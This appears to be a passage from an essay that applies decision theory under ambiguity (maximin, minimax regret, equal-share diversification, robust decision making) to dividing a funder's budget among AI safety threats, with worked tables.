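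Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule between expected value and the worst case. The funder weights each view by its credibility, applies a function to the expected value under each view, and takes the weighted average of the results. If the function is linear, this is ordinary expected value. If it flattens as values rise, a shortfall under one view counts for more than an equal gain under another, and as the flattening becomes extreme the rule approaches maxmin expected utility.

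With equal weight on the two views above and the curve −exp(−*kx*), where *k* measures the dislike of ambiguity, A gets all the money when *k* is below about 0.48. A's share is 71 percent when *k* is 1 and 58 percent when *k* is 2, and it approaches 44 percent as *k* grows. The views and their weights describe the evidence, while the curve describes the temperament of the person deciding. Under the older rule, maxmin expected utility, an observer cannot tell whether a wide set of views reflects poor evidence or a cautious temperament.

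Both rules can explain a pattern of choices that expected value cannot. Klibanoff and colleagues take their example from a 1961 paper by Daniel Ellsberg. Someone draws a ball that is red with probability one third and otherwise black or yellow, in unknown proportions. A person may prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities supports both preferences, since the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. In both cases, the person picks the bet with the known chance. Klibanoff and colleagues concede that the rationality of such choices is debatable, and a funder who thinks they are a mistake has little reason to adopt either rule.

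### Why large errors lead to equal shares

The rules above allow for errors in the probabilities but take the payoffs of 10, 8 and 6 as given. *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* (Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, 2011) allows for errors in the whole model. The 1/N strategy divides money equally among *N* options. As early as the fourth century, a rabbi recommended a third in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand.

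Their investor divides a fixed sum among several assets and has a best guess at the joint distribution of their losses. The investor also considers every other distribution within a chosen radius of that guess, measured by Wasserstein distance. This is roughly the average amount by which outcomes would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. The investor picks the portfolio with the lowest worst-case risk across these distributions. Risk might mean the expected loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation, or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases.

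Pflug and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss is the loss on the best guess plus the radius multiplied by a constant and by the portfolio's norm, which measures how concentrated the portfolio is. In the standard case, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 when everything goes to one option, 0.71 for an even split between two and 0.58 for equal thirds.

The second part has this form because the most damaging error lowers payoffs most where the investor has put the most money. If the whole budget is in A and the error has size 3, the payoff can fall by 3. If the budget is split into thirds, the worst error of the same size lowers each of the three payoffs by 1.73, so the total falls by 1.73. Among portfolios that spend the whole budget, equal shares have the smallest norm. As the radius grows, the second part outweighs the first, and the best portfolio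 approaches equal shares.

For a funder who cares only about expected value, the constant is 1. In the running example, the worst-case expected value is

5*a* + 2.4*b* + 1.2*c* − *r* × √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*²),

where *r* is the radius in points of risk. The best allocations, with shares in percent, are:

| Radius *r* | A | B | C | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.6 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 or more |
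| 3 | 89 | 11 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 63 | 27 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 46 | 31 | 23 | −2.7 |
| 50 | 36 | 33 | 31 | −26.0 |

The funder gives everything to A until the radius reaches 2.6, about half of A's expected value. Even when the radius equals the largest payoff in the table, A gets twice as much as C. In financial markets, equal shares can become optimal much sooner. Pflug and colleagues tested seven market indices using weekly returns from 2007 to 2010, and equal shares became exactly optimal once the allowed error, summed over the seven indices, reached 2.6 percentage points a week. Average weekly returns are tiny compared with how much returns vary from week to week, so a modest error is enough to hide the differences between indices.

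### Whether safety research meets the conditions

The result depends on what kind of error the funder allows for. Pflug and colleagues note that their proof does not cover the Kullback–Leibler distance, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are. That distance allows probability to move only among outcomes that the best guess already includes. In the running example, these are worlds A, B and C, and as the radius widens the funder reaches the maximin shares of 26, 32 and 43 percent. Doubt about which threat is real therefore does not support equal thirds. The funder must also doubt how much research on each threat would achieve, which is easy to doubt in AI safety.

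The proof also assumes that errors of a given size are equally likely in every option's payoff. If errors about C could be twice as large as errors about A or B, the shares of A, B and C would approach 44, 44 and 11 percent. In *Model Misspecification and Underdiversification*, Uppal and Wang (2003) found that when overall ambiguity is high, small differences in ambiguity between stocks are enough to leave an investor with a clearly underdiversified portfolio. *Keynes Meets Markowitz* (2009) describes a similar bias towards the few assets an investor knows well. Funders probably know more about research against misuse, where they can test today's models for dangerous capabilities, than about the slow loss of human control. An ambiguity-averse funder would then give misuse more than an equal share just because it is more familiar.

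The third condition is that the funder spends the whole budget. *Strategies with minimal norm are optimal for expected utility maximization* (Carassus and Wiesel 2023, published in *Finance and Stochastics* in 2025) extends the result to investors with a concave utility function, for whom each extra dollar matters no more than the one before. As the radius grows, the best portfolio approaches the permitted portfolio with the smallest norm. That means equal shares if the investor must put at least some fixed amount into risky assets, and investing nothing if the investor may keep the money. A funder who must give A at least half would end up with a split of 50, 25 and 25 percent.

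The last column of the table shows why. Once the radius passes about 5.7 points, even the best allocation has a negative worst-case expected value, so keeping the money is better. At that point the shares are 58, 28 and 14 percent, the closest to equal thirds that a funder who can hold money back gets. A foundation with an endowment can hold money back, but a government programme that loses its unspent budget at year's end often cannot. Keeping the money is also risky if research will be worth less later. A funder could treat keeping the money as a fourth uncertain option, and its share would approach a quarter of the budget if it were as uncertain as the others.

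The table contains negative values because the proof sets no lower limit on payoffs, so research can do harm, as safety research sometimes might. If research can be wasted but not harmful, no allocation scores below zero. In that case, once the radius reaches about 8.7 points, the funder is allowing for the possibility that no research helps at all. Every allocation then has a worst case of zero, and the argument for equal shares no longer holds.

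Safety research therefore only partly meets the conditions. The argument fits best when a funder must spend its budget, cannot tell which of its estimates are better, and believes that research on any of the threats could backfire. Pflug and colleagues say they do not recommend equal shares in general.

### How equal shares have performed in stock markets

The best-known evidence for equal shares comes from *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), which compared equal division with 14 methods of choosing an optimal portfolio, using seven sets of monthly stock returns. Each method estimated its inputs from past data, and the resulting portfolio was tested on later months. No method was consistently better than equal shares in return relative to risk, value to a risk-averse investor, or the amount of trading required.

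Estimation error explains most of this. A 2006 draft by DeMiguel and colleagues gives an example with two assets that have the same true return of 8 percent a year and a correlation of 0.99. If an investor estimates the first asset's return as 9 percent, the standard formula recommends putting 635 percent of the money into the first asset, funded in part by selling borrowed shares of the second worth 535 percent. Investors usually have 60 or 120 months of data. With realistic US figures, the standard method would need more than 3,000 months to be expected to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50.

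*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no method beat equal shares on all of them, although more methods than before did so on particular datasets. The standard optimised portfolio had a Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe asset, divided by variability) of 0.42 on one dataset, against 0.19 for equal shares, but on another it had 0.06 against 0.22. An investor could not have known beforehand on which datasets the optimised portfolio would do better.

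Funders of AI safety research have much worse data than these investors, since nobody has even one month of observed returns on preventing an AI catastrophe. That seems to favour equal shares, but differences between the two problems weaken the comparison. A funder cannot put a negative share such as minus 535 percent into a threat, so its worst mistake is to give everything to the wrong one. Investors also gain from smoother returns, which matter less to a funder who only wants to prevent the catastrophe. DeMiguel and colleagues found that optimising does better when there are few options and when the true best portfolio is much better than equal shares. A funder choosing among three threats meets the first condition, and also meets the second if some lines of research are worth many times more than others.

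With straight-line returns, equal thirds do exactly as well on average as picking one threat at random, so a funder whose estimates are better than a random pick should expect to do better by backing its favourite. Diminishing returns make equal shares more competitive. With square-root returns, a funder that mistakenly swaps the shares of A and B gets 4.48, against 4.97 from equal thirds and 5.67 from the split it meant to make. If that is the only mistake it might make, it should still trust its estimates as long as it expects to get the order right more than about 40 percent of the time. DeMiguel and colleagues offer equal shares as a benchmark that more elaborate methods should have to beat, not as a recommendation, and a funder could use them in the same way.

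### When evidence stops mattering

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who must decide whether to replace the status quo with a new policy, using data that cannot fully settle which is better. They prove that, under a fairly weak condition, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal under maximin. Leonard Savage made a similar complaint about maximin in 1951.

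For example, suppose a new line of research either removes 6 points of risk or adds 1, and a pilot study identifies the true case 95 percent of the time. Backing the research whenever the pilot looks good removes 5.7 points on average in the good case and adds 0.05 in the bad one. Never backing it changes nothing in either case. Maximin compares only the worst cases, and no change is better than adding 0.05, so a funder who follows it rejects the research whatever the pilot shows. The decision would be the same if the pilot were 99.9 percent accurate.

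The proof requires the status quo to be at its worst in some case where the new policy would not help. This condition can fail for AI. Suppose the funder looks at the total risk, which without the research is 40 percent in the good case, where the research helps, and 10 percent in the bad case, where it does not. The good case now has the higher risk, and always funding the research lowers that risk the most. The funder therefore backs the research and again ignores the pilot, even if the pilot shows that the research does harm.

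Maximin also gives the funder no reason to prefer one allocation to another if some catastrophe is beyond the reach of research. If a world D is added in which the danger comes from something that none of the funded work addresses, every allocation has a worst result of zero. Similarly, Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when both the old policy and the new one could be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically optimal under maximin. World D is plausible, given how much probability the researchers surveyed by Clarke and colleagues put on "other scenarios".

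The funder could ignore world D because all allocations do equally badly there, and go back to 26, 32 and 43 percent. But if research aimed at D could remove even a tenth of a point, the tie would disappear, and maximin would give D 96 percent of the budget to guarantee 0.1 points in every world. Maxmin expected utility works better, as long as the views agree about D. If the funder and its colleague both give D a probability of one fifth and scale down their other probabilities, the value of funding A, B or C falls by a fifth on both views, and the budget still splits 44 to 56 between A and B.

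## Minimax regret and the shares it gives

Maximin gives the most money to the threat on which research achieves least. The economist Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Leonard Savage called that rule "ultrapessimistic" in a 1951 article. The same article proposed minimax regret, under which a result is measured against the best the money could have achieved. Removing 1 point of risk is a poor result under maximin wherever it happens, but under minimax regret it is poor if the money could have removed 10 points and perfect if it could have removed only 1.

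### Working out the shares

If threat A is real, the best allocation gives A everything and removes 10 points. An allocation that gives A the share *a* removes 10*a*, so its regret is 10(1 − *a*). In the same way, its regret is 8(1 − *b*) in world B and 6(1 − *c*) in world C.

As with the worst results under maximin, the funder makes the largest of these as small as possible by making all three equal. Call the common regret *r*. Each threat's share is then 1 − *r*/payoff, and the three shares must add up to 1:

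3 − *r* × (1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6) = 1.

This gives *r* = 5.1 and shares of about 49 percent for A, 36 for B and 15 for C. With *n* threats, *r* is *n* − 1 divided by the sum of 1/payoff over all of them. The table compares this split with others, in points of risk:

| Allocation | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 0 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 5.0 |
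| Equal thirds | 6.7 | 5.3 | 4 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| Maximin shares (26, 32, 43 percent) | 7.4 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Minimax-regret shares (49, 36, 15 percent) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Compared with giving everything to A, the minimax regret split cuts the funder's largest regret from 8 to 5.1 but lowers expected value by 1.5 points. It guarantees a limit only on regret. If C is real, the split removes just 0.9 points, whereas the maximin shares would remove 2.55.

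Minimax regret, like maximin, uses no probabilities, but the two rules respond to payoffs in opposite ways. If research on C removed 4 points instead of 6, maximin would raise C's share from 43 to 53 percent, while minimax regret would cut it to zero. Splitting the money between A and B alone, 56 to 44, leaves a regret of 4.4 if either of them is real. Giving C nothing leaves a regret of at most 4 if C is real, so moving money to C would raise the largest regret. The formula gives C a negative share in this case, so the funder drops C and solves again for A and B. C gets money only if its payoff is above about 4.4.

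This also fixes a problem with maximin, which gave 96 percent of the budget to threat D even though research could reduce it by only a tenth of a point. Under minimax regret, D gets nothing and the other shares stay at 49, 36 and 15 percent. The same holds if research cannot affect D at all, since every allocation then has zero regret in world D.

The benefit of spreading money shrinks as the list of threats grows. With two threats that have the same payoff, an equal split halves the largest regret. With ten, an equal split reduces it by only a tenth, because nine tenths of the money goes to the wrong threats whichever one is real.

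If the chances of A, B and C are 26, 32 and 43 percent, the whole budget has an expected value of 2.55 points in any of the three threats. Every allocation then has the same expected value and an expected regret of 5.1. No allocation can therefore have a largest regret below 5.1, because the largest regret can't be smaller than the average. The split gives up no expected value only if the funder holds these beliefs, because on any other probabilities, putting the whole budget into at least one of the threats has a higher expected value.

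### Dividing people between treatments

Manski has used minimax regret to argue that governments should often split a population between policies. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a new disease called x-pox. Everyone will catch it, and anyone who isn't treated effectively will die. There are two treatments, and researchers know that one works but not which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half survive.

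The split reduces the agency's largest regret from the loss of the whole population to the loss of half. Manski thinks a reasonable agency could choose either plan. A community can hedge this way, but an individual cannot, because each person takes one treatment and lives or dies.

Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, adds probabilities to this example. Everyone agrees that the first treatment has a 30 percent chance of being the one that works and the second a 70 percent chance. If the agency counts every survivor equally, it should give everyone the second treatment and accept a 30 percent chance that humanity dies out. If it values the logarithm of the proportion who survive, it should give the second treatment to 70 percent of people and the first to 30 percent. The logarithm makes losing everyone infinitely bad, and Manski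 would probably choose a function with this property. People choosing for themselves would all take the second treatment, so only a central agency could produce this split.

Often one of the options is familiar. Suppose that an established treatment is known to achieve *W*, and that a new one might achieve anything from *L*, which is worse, to *U*, which is better. The planner gives the new treatment to a share *s* of the population. If it turns out as well as possible, the regret is (*U* − *W*)(1 − *s*), because the people who stayed on the old treatment missed the gain. If it turns out as badly as possible, the regret is (*W* − *L*)*s*. The first amount falls as *s* rises and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they meet:

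*s* = (*U* − *W*) / (*U* − *L*).

A research funder can use the same formula. If an established line of work would remove 4 points of risk if it got the whole budget, and a new one might remove anything from 0 to 10, the new line gets 6/10 of the money and the largest possible regret is 2.4 points. The funder doesn't have to estimate which values in that range are most likely.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) extends the formula to two uncertain options. Each option's share is its largest possible advantage over the other, divided by the sum of the two largest possible advantages. Suppose that research against misuse would remove between 3 and 6 points and research on misaligned systems between 0 and 10, and that any combination of the two is possible. Misalignment research could be better by up to 7 points and misuse research by up to 6, so misalignment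 gets 7/13 of the money, about 54 percent. Maximin gives everything to misuse, because misuse research removes at least 3 points and misalignment research might remove none.

In the same paper, Manski treats rival scientific theories as possible states of the world, so a planner can choose a policy without accepting one theory and rejecting the others. A funder with several threat models is in the same position. The planner can call the choice reasonable but not optimal, and the method covers only the theories the planner has listed.

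With two options, each better in some world, minimax regret always splits between them. The 2005 paper proves this under mild conditions. But Stoye (2006), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments*, found that with three or more such options the rule may give everyone the same treatment. This happens in the running example if the funder can also support general research that would remove 5 points if A is real, 3 if B is real and 1 if C is real. Giving general research the whole budget leaves a regret of 5 in every world, slightly below the 5.1 of the best split among A, B and C, and no mix of general research with the other three does better. A funder following the rule therefore gives everything to general research, although that isn't the best use of the money in any world. On the funder's best guess, general research is worth 3.6 points and A is worth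 5.

### Changing the shares as results arrive

The argument for splitting is stronger when decisions repeat. If x-pox came in two waves, the agency could split the first group in half, see which treatment worked, and save everyone in the second. Manski develops this into a procedure called adaptive minimax regret, in which the planner recalculates the split for each new group using the results from earlier groups.

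The 2009 paper applies it to a school district that is considering a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. Under the existing curriculum, pupils complete an average of 2.7 grades in their four years of high school. Nobody knows how pupils in the new programme will do, so their average could be anything from 0 to 4, and the first group's share is (4 − 2.7)/4, or 0.325. A year later, 90 percent of the pupils in the programme have completed their first grade. The average must then be at least 0.9, and it can be at most 3.9, since a tenth of the pupils have already missed a grade. The later years narrow the range further:

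| Years of results | Possible average, in grades completed | Share of pupils in the programme | Largest regret, in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 0.325 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 1 | 0 |

Each group gets the split whose largest possible regret is smallest given the evidence at the time, so the procedure never gives one group of pupils a worse split to benefit later groups. Manski contrasts this with ordinary trials, which enrol a small fraction of the population, often stop early, and then have to rely on stand-ins for the outcome that matters, such as cholesterol levels in place of heart attacks.

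An AI safety funder has only stand-ins for the outcome it cares about. The school district can eventually count the grades its pupils completed, but nobody can measure how much a research programme reduced the risk of catastrophe. A funder might learn how often a monitoring method catches sabotage planted in a test, but that narrows the range of the method's possible value only as far as the test resembles what a much more capable system would do. The shares would therefore move more slowly than in the school example and might never reach 0 or 1.

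### Noisy and partial evidence

Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes evidence into account. In the earlier example, the pilot study is right 95 percent of the time and the research either removes 6 points of risk or adds 1. Always funding the research has a maximum regret of 1, and never funding it has a maximum regret of 6. Funding it only when the pilot looks good has an average regret of 0.3 if the research reduces risk and 0.05 if it adds risk. The funder can lower the maximum from 0.3 to 0.24 by also giving the research a fifth of the money when the pilot looks bad, which makes the average regret 0.24 in both cases.

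The answer is nearly all-or-nothing, as is typical once there are direct data. Manski's 2005 paper considers a trial of a new treatment, whose outcome is either success or failure, against an old treatment with a known success rate. If every success counts equally, the minimax-regret planner gives everyone the old treatment when the number of successes is below a threshold, gives everyone the new one when it is above, and splits the population only when it equals the threshold. Even a small trial can therefore remove most of the spreading that the rule recommends when there are no data.

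Exact minimax-regret rules are hard to find. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) covers a planner choosing between two treatments based on results from samples of people. When the samples are the same size, the rule is to choose the treatment with more successes. When one treatment is untested, the planner can give the tested one to a share of people equal to its success rate, so seven successes in ten trials would mean 70 percent. For most other sample sizes nobody has a formula, and the paper approximates the rule by computer.

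The method, fictitious play, has the funder play many rounds against an imaginary opponent who picks which threat is real. In each round, both sides choose the best reply to the other's average choice so far. In the running example, if the funder starts by giving everything to A, the opponent picks B, where the regret is 8. The funder then backs B, so its average is an even split between A and B. Regret for that split is highest in world C, so the opponent picks C. Over many rounds, the funder's average approaches 49, 36 and 15 percent for A, B and C, and the opponent's approaches the hidden probabilities of 26, 32 and 43 percent.

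When the data are noisy, an all-or-nothing rule can send the whole population to the wrong treatment. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes squaring the regret before averaging it over the possible results of a trial, so that one large mistake counts for more than several small ones. Suppose a new policy is better by 1 unit and a trial estimates the difference with a standard error of 1. A planner who follows the sign of the estimate has a 16 percent chance of losing the whole unit. Under the squared criterion, the chance of losing more than 0.95 of it falls to 1.4 percent, but the average loss rises from 0.16 to about 0.21.

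The rule behind these figures is simple. If *t* is the estimated advantage of the new policy divided by its standard error, the new policy gets the share

e^(2*at*) / (e^(2*at*) + 1),

where *a* is 1.23 if the trial measures exactly what the planner cares about. An estimate of zero gives an even split, an estimate one standard error above zero gives the new policy 92 percent, and an estimate of two gives it 99 percent.

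Trials often measure a slightly different effect from the policy's, because the people in them are not the people the policy will affect. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu, 2023) allows the true effect to differ from the effect in the trial by up to some amount *k*. As *k* grows, *a* shrinks and the shares move towards half and half, but the planner splits whatever *k* is.

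Under ordinary minimax regret, by contrast, the planner follows the sign of the estimate when *k* is below about 1.25 standard errors and splits only when *k* is larger, as *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* explains. If *k* is 2 standard errors and the estimate is one standard error above zero, the new policy gets 79 percent. AI safety research seems likely to be above the threshold for splitting. Most experiments use today's models, while the threats concern later ones, so *k* is probably large compared with ordinary measurement error.

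When the evidence leaves that much uncertain, minimax regret may not determine the shares. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that if *k* is large enough, infinitely many rules have the smallest possible maximum regret, and some of them recommend substantially different policies on the same data. They select the rule that splits least often, which in their main example splits only when the estimated range for the new policy's effect includes both benefit and harm. A funder that promises to follow minimax regret would have to say which of these rules it will use before anyone could predict its grants.

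### When everyone shares one outcome

In x-pox, splitting guarantees that half the people survive. It can't guarantee partial survival when a catastrophe kills either everyone or no one. Suppose there are two equally likely threats, A and B, and exactly one is real. The real one carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, which spending the whole budget on it would cut to 20 percent. If the funder gives everything to A, the risk is 20 percent if A is real and 30 percent if B is real, for an average of 25 percent. If it splits the money evenly, the risk is 25 percent either way. Humanity's chances are the same under both plans, so a funder who accepts the equal probabilities has no reason to prefer the split.

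The agency in x-pox could prefer the split because it cared about how many people survived, and could reasonably think that losing everyone is more than twice as bad as losing half. With extinction, a split gives an intermediate chance of survival in each world, but either everyone survives or no one does, so no such preference can apply.

Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, offers a test of whether the split is attractive. The mathematics of minimax regret is the same whether a share of 49 percent means treating 49 percent of the people or treating everyone with a probability of 49 percent. A funder could therefore draw lots, with a 49 percent chance that A gets the whole budget, 36 percent for B and 15 percent for C. Before the draw, the chance of catastrophe in each world is the same as under the split. Most grant committees would presumably call the lottery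 reckless and the split prudent, but nothing supports that judgement if returns are linear and only survival matters.

The squared criterion does distinguish the lottery from the split. If A is real, the average squared regret is 51 under the lottery and 26 under the split. But the chance of catastrophe is the same under both, so the criterion penalises the funder for being badly wrong. Donors who divide their gifts to be sure of having done some good have a similar motive, and the same objection applies.

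The x-pox argument also fails for catastrophes short of extinction. Dividing research money between threats does not give different people different protection, because a method that works can protect everyone. Different countries or companies could adopt different safeguards, which would be more like treating half the people each way, but this would help only if a failure in one place stayed there. An engineered pathogen or an AI system that had copied itself widely would not stay in one place.

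Manski ends the 2009 paper with the same warning about climate policy. Governments could set different emissions rules for different firms and households, but they could not confine the consequences to the emitters, because "we inhabit one Earth". The formulas for splitting a population assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that this is the default assumption in the literature.

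A funder who wants to spread money against a shared catastrophe can still refuse to use probabilities, and Manski's 2005 paper offers a political argument for doing so. People who disagree about how likely each world is can't agree on what maximises expected value, but they can agree on a minimax-regret split if they accept the same list of worlds and the same payoffs. A split is also easier to negotiate than funding only one threat. This suits AI safety, where equally informed researchers put most of their probability on different threats. The argument is weaker if they also disagree about what research on each threat would achieve, because those payoffs determine the shares, and they probably do disagree.

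The refusal also has to be sincere. A funder who believes A's probability is clearly above the hidden 26 percent, and who uses that belief in other decisions, accepts a lower chance of survival in exchange for a guarantee about regret. On the funder's best guess, the loss is the 1.5 points of expected value in the first table.

Diminishing returns make this loss of expected value much smaller. If the good done grows with the square root of the money, minimax regret gives A 45 percent, B 35 and C 20, with a largest regret of 3.3. That split has an expected value of 5.3, about 0.4 points less than the 5.7 from the split of 78, 18 and 4 percent that maximises expected value. Funders following the two rules would then no longer disagree about whether to fund B and C, only about how much to give them.

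## Robust decision making and good-enough thresholds

Maximin and minimax regret start from a finished payoff table and end with one allocation. Analysts who use *robust decision making* (RDM) start from a plan that somebody already favours and look for futures in which it fails. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions. Lempert and colleagues at RAND, who developed RDM around the turn of the millennium, call a plan robust if it does reasonably well against its rivals in a wide range of plausible futures.

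### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

The decision makers begin by writing down their goals, the actions open to them, what they are unsure about, and how they think these affect one another. Analysts turn this into a computer model and choose a few candidate plans to test, often including one that an agency has already proposed. The model only has to work out what would follow from a given set of assumptions, not forecast what will happen, so the analysts can run it on sets of assumptions that contradict each other.

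The analysts then run each plan on a computer under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, each describing one possible future, and mark which results meet the decision makers' goals. Traditional scenario planning used only a handful of futures, and Mogensen and Thorstad cite a standard guide that recommends two or three to keep the work manageable.

Thousands of results are too many to read one by one, so the analysts look for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails, a step known as *scenario discovery*. For a city's water plan, the description might be "demand grows by more than 2 percent a year and rainfall drops by a tenth". A program searches for a few conditions that cover most of the futures in which the plan fails and few of those in which it works. Adding conditions makes the description more accurate but harder to use. The decision makers then discuss how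 likely those conditions are, which is easier than agreeing on probabilities for everything in the model.

The analysts then revise the plan to address its weak points and test it again. They also search unexamined parts of the model for futures that contradict their conclusions. They stop when another round would bring little improvement or take too much time or money.

A funder can do a small version of robust decision making by hand. Suppose it favours the minimax-regret shares of 49, 36 and 15 percent for A, B and C and wants to remove at least 2 points of risk. It is unsure of the payoffs in the table as well as which threat is real, so it lets each payoff vary from half to one and a half times the listed value. If A is real, the plan always removes at least 2 points. If B is real, the plan fails whenever spending the whole budget on B would remove less than about 5.5 points. If C is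 real, the plan always fails, because even at C's highest payoff of 9 points, a 15 percent share removes only 1.3 points.

The funder's plan fails if C is real, or if B is real and research on B disappoints. Moving money around cannot fix this, because reaching 2 points in all of these futures would take 157 percent of the budget. The funder has to lower its standard, find better projects on B and C, or accept the weakness.

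### A worked study of taxes and subsidies

*Carrots and sticks for new technology* (Robalino and Lempert, 2000), an early application of the method, studied when a government should subsidise clean technology in addition to taxing carbon. In standard economic theory, a carbon tax is the cheapest way to cut emissions unless markets fail in some other way as well. Many governments prefer subsidies, which are more popular.

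In their model, thousands of economic decisions add up to the world economy. Producers choose among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions, and they differ in what they want from a technology and how much they dislike risk. A new technology may become cheaper as more producers use it, and producers learn how well it works by asking others who have tried it. Early users therefore help later ones, which is a reason to subsidise early use. The model has more than 40 parameters, many of which had no good estimates.

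Robalino and Lempert took plausible ranges for the parameters from earlier research. They also required the model to reproduce 1995 market shares and emissions, and ruled out futures in which a technology went from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years. A search program found 1,611 varied sets of parameters that met these conditions. Yearly carbon emissions over the following century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

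They compared three policies, each of which could change as events unfolded:

- A tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5 percent a year, but drops back if the world economy stops growing.
- A subsidy covers 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends if that technology takes half the market, or if it has less than a fifth after 15 years.
- A combined policy uses both.

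Testing every policy against every combination of parameters would have taken too long and produced uninterpretable results. Robalino and Lempert therefore statistically analyzed the 1,611 futures to find which factors most affected the spread of low-emission technology. They kept four: how much costs fall with use, how fast producers learn from each other, how much producers dislike risk, and how much their preferences differ. They added the damage from climate change, ran the policies on a grid of these five factors, and held the other parameters at their averages. They scored each policy by its regret, measured in the value of world output from 1995 to 2045.

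The tax alone did best when producers were similar, learned little from each other and gained little from wider use of a technology. When these effects were larger, combining the tax with subsidies did better, and output also varied less. Subsidies alone were never a viable response. The combined policy had the higher expected value even if a government saw only about a one-in-three chance that the effects were important.

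RDM can help people who disagree about the probability, as that last figure shows. An official who puts it at 40 percent and one who puts it at 90 should both choose the combined policy. Only people with estimates near or below a third have a reason to keep arguing about the number.

Robalino and Lempert searched about 5,000 points across the full range of parameters for cases that contradicted this result. Apart from the cases they already knew of, the tax alone did better only when producers did not learn from each other, when they learned little and had identical preferences, or when energy costs had no effect on growth. In some other futures, the results varied too much from run to run to show which policy was better. They acknowledge that this search cannot rule out other exceptions, and that their model of learning is probably a poor picture of how producers exchange information.

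An AI safety funder would have trouble copying this study. The energy model had to reproduce a real market, which ruled out some combinations of assumptions. There is no AI catastrophe on record to check a model against, so a funder would have to judge which futures are plausible, and two funders could choose very different sets.

### Plans that change and plans that tolerate error

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* is a related method for plans that have to change over a long period. Planners work out when each action would stop being good enough, what could replace it, and what to measure to see that point coming. This gives them a map of possible routes and the signs that should make them switch routes.

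Such methods suit problems like the one Thorstad describes in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to plan a century of flood defences for London. The planners risked flooding historic areas if they built a wall too low and wasting billions of pounds if they built it too high, and climate models could not reliably predict local conditions that far ahead. They used new methods for deep uncertainty as well as traditional decision analysis.

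In the running example, a funder that can wait and learn does better than one that cannot. Suppose it spends half its budget in the maximin shares, finds out which threat is real, and spends the other half on it. It then removes at least 4.3 points in every world, compared with 2.55 if it spends everything at once. The advantage disappears if the evidence comes too late for the remaining money to help, or if it points to the wrong threat.

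*Info-gap decision theory*, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is for people who will give a best estimate but not a full set of probabilities. They set a standard and prefer the option that would still meet it if their estimate were furthest from the truth. Suppose the funder measures errors as Pflug and colleagues did for investors, so that an error of a given size does more damage to a concentrated allocation. The table gives the allocations that tolerate the largest error, with shares in percent:

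| Expected value the funder insists on | A | B | C | Largest error it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 28 | 14 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 71 | 25 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 2.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

A demanding funder concentrates its money on A because only A has a high enough expected value to leave room for error. Critics say that info-gap theory is maximin under another name, and these figures support them, because the allocation for an expected value of 2 is almost the same as the one with the best worst case for an error of 3. The two methods still differ in what the funder has to specify, and some people may find it easier to say what result they need than how wrong they might be.

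### Setting a standard for the three threats

People who work with RDM often recommend robust satisficing as the rule for the final choice. In the running example, the funder sets a standard of *t* points of risk removed and looks for the allocation that reaches it in the most worlds. It needs a share of *t*/10 for A, *t*/8 for B and *t*/6 for C, and it can afford all of them if

*t* × (1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6) ≤ 1.

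The highest standard the funder can meet in all three worlds is 2.55 points. This is also the maximin value, because the best achievable worst-case result is the highest standard that can be met in every world. If the funder gives up on C, it can remove 4.44 points whether A or B is real. It can meet a standard above 4.44 points in only one world.

| Standard, in points of risk removed | Most worlds in which the funder can meet it | Threats it can cover |
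|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.55 | 3 | A, B and C |
| Above 2.55, up to 3.43 | 2 | Any two |
| Above 3.43, up to 3.75 | 2 | A and B, or A and C |
| Above 3.75, up to 4.44 | 2 | A and B |
| Above 4.44, up to 6 | 1 | Any one |
| Above 6, up to 8 | 1 | A or B |
| Above 8, up to 10 | 1 | A |

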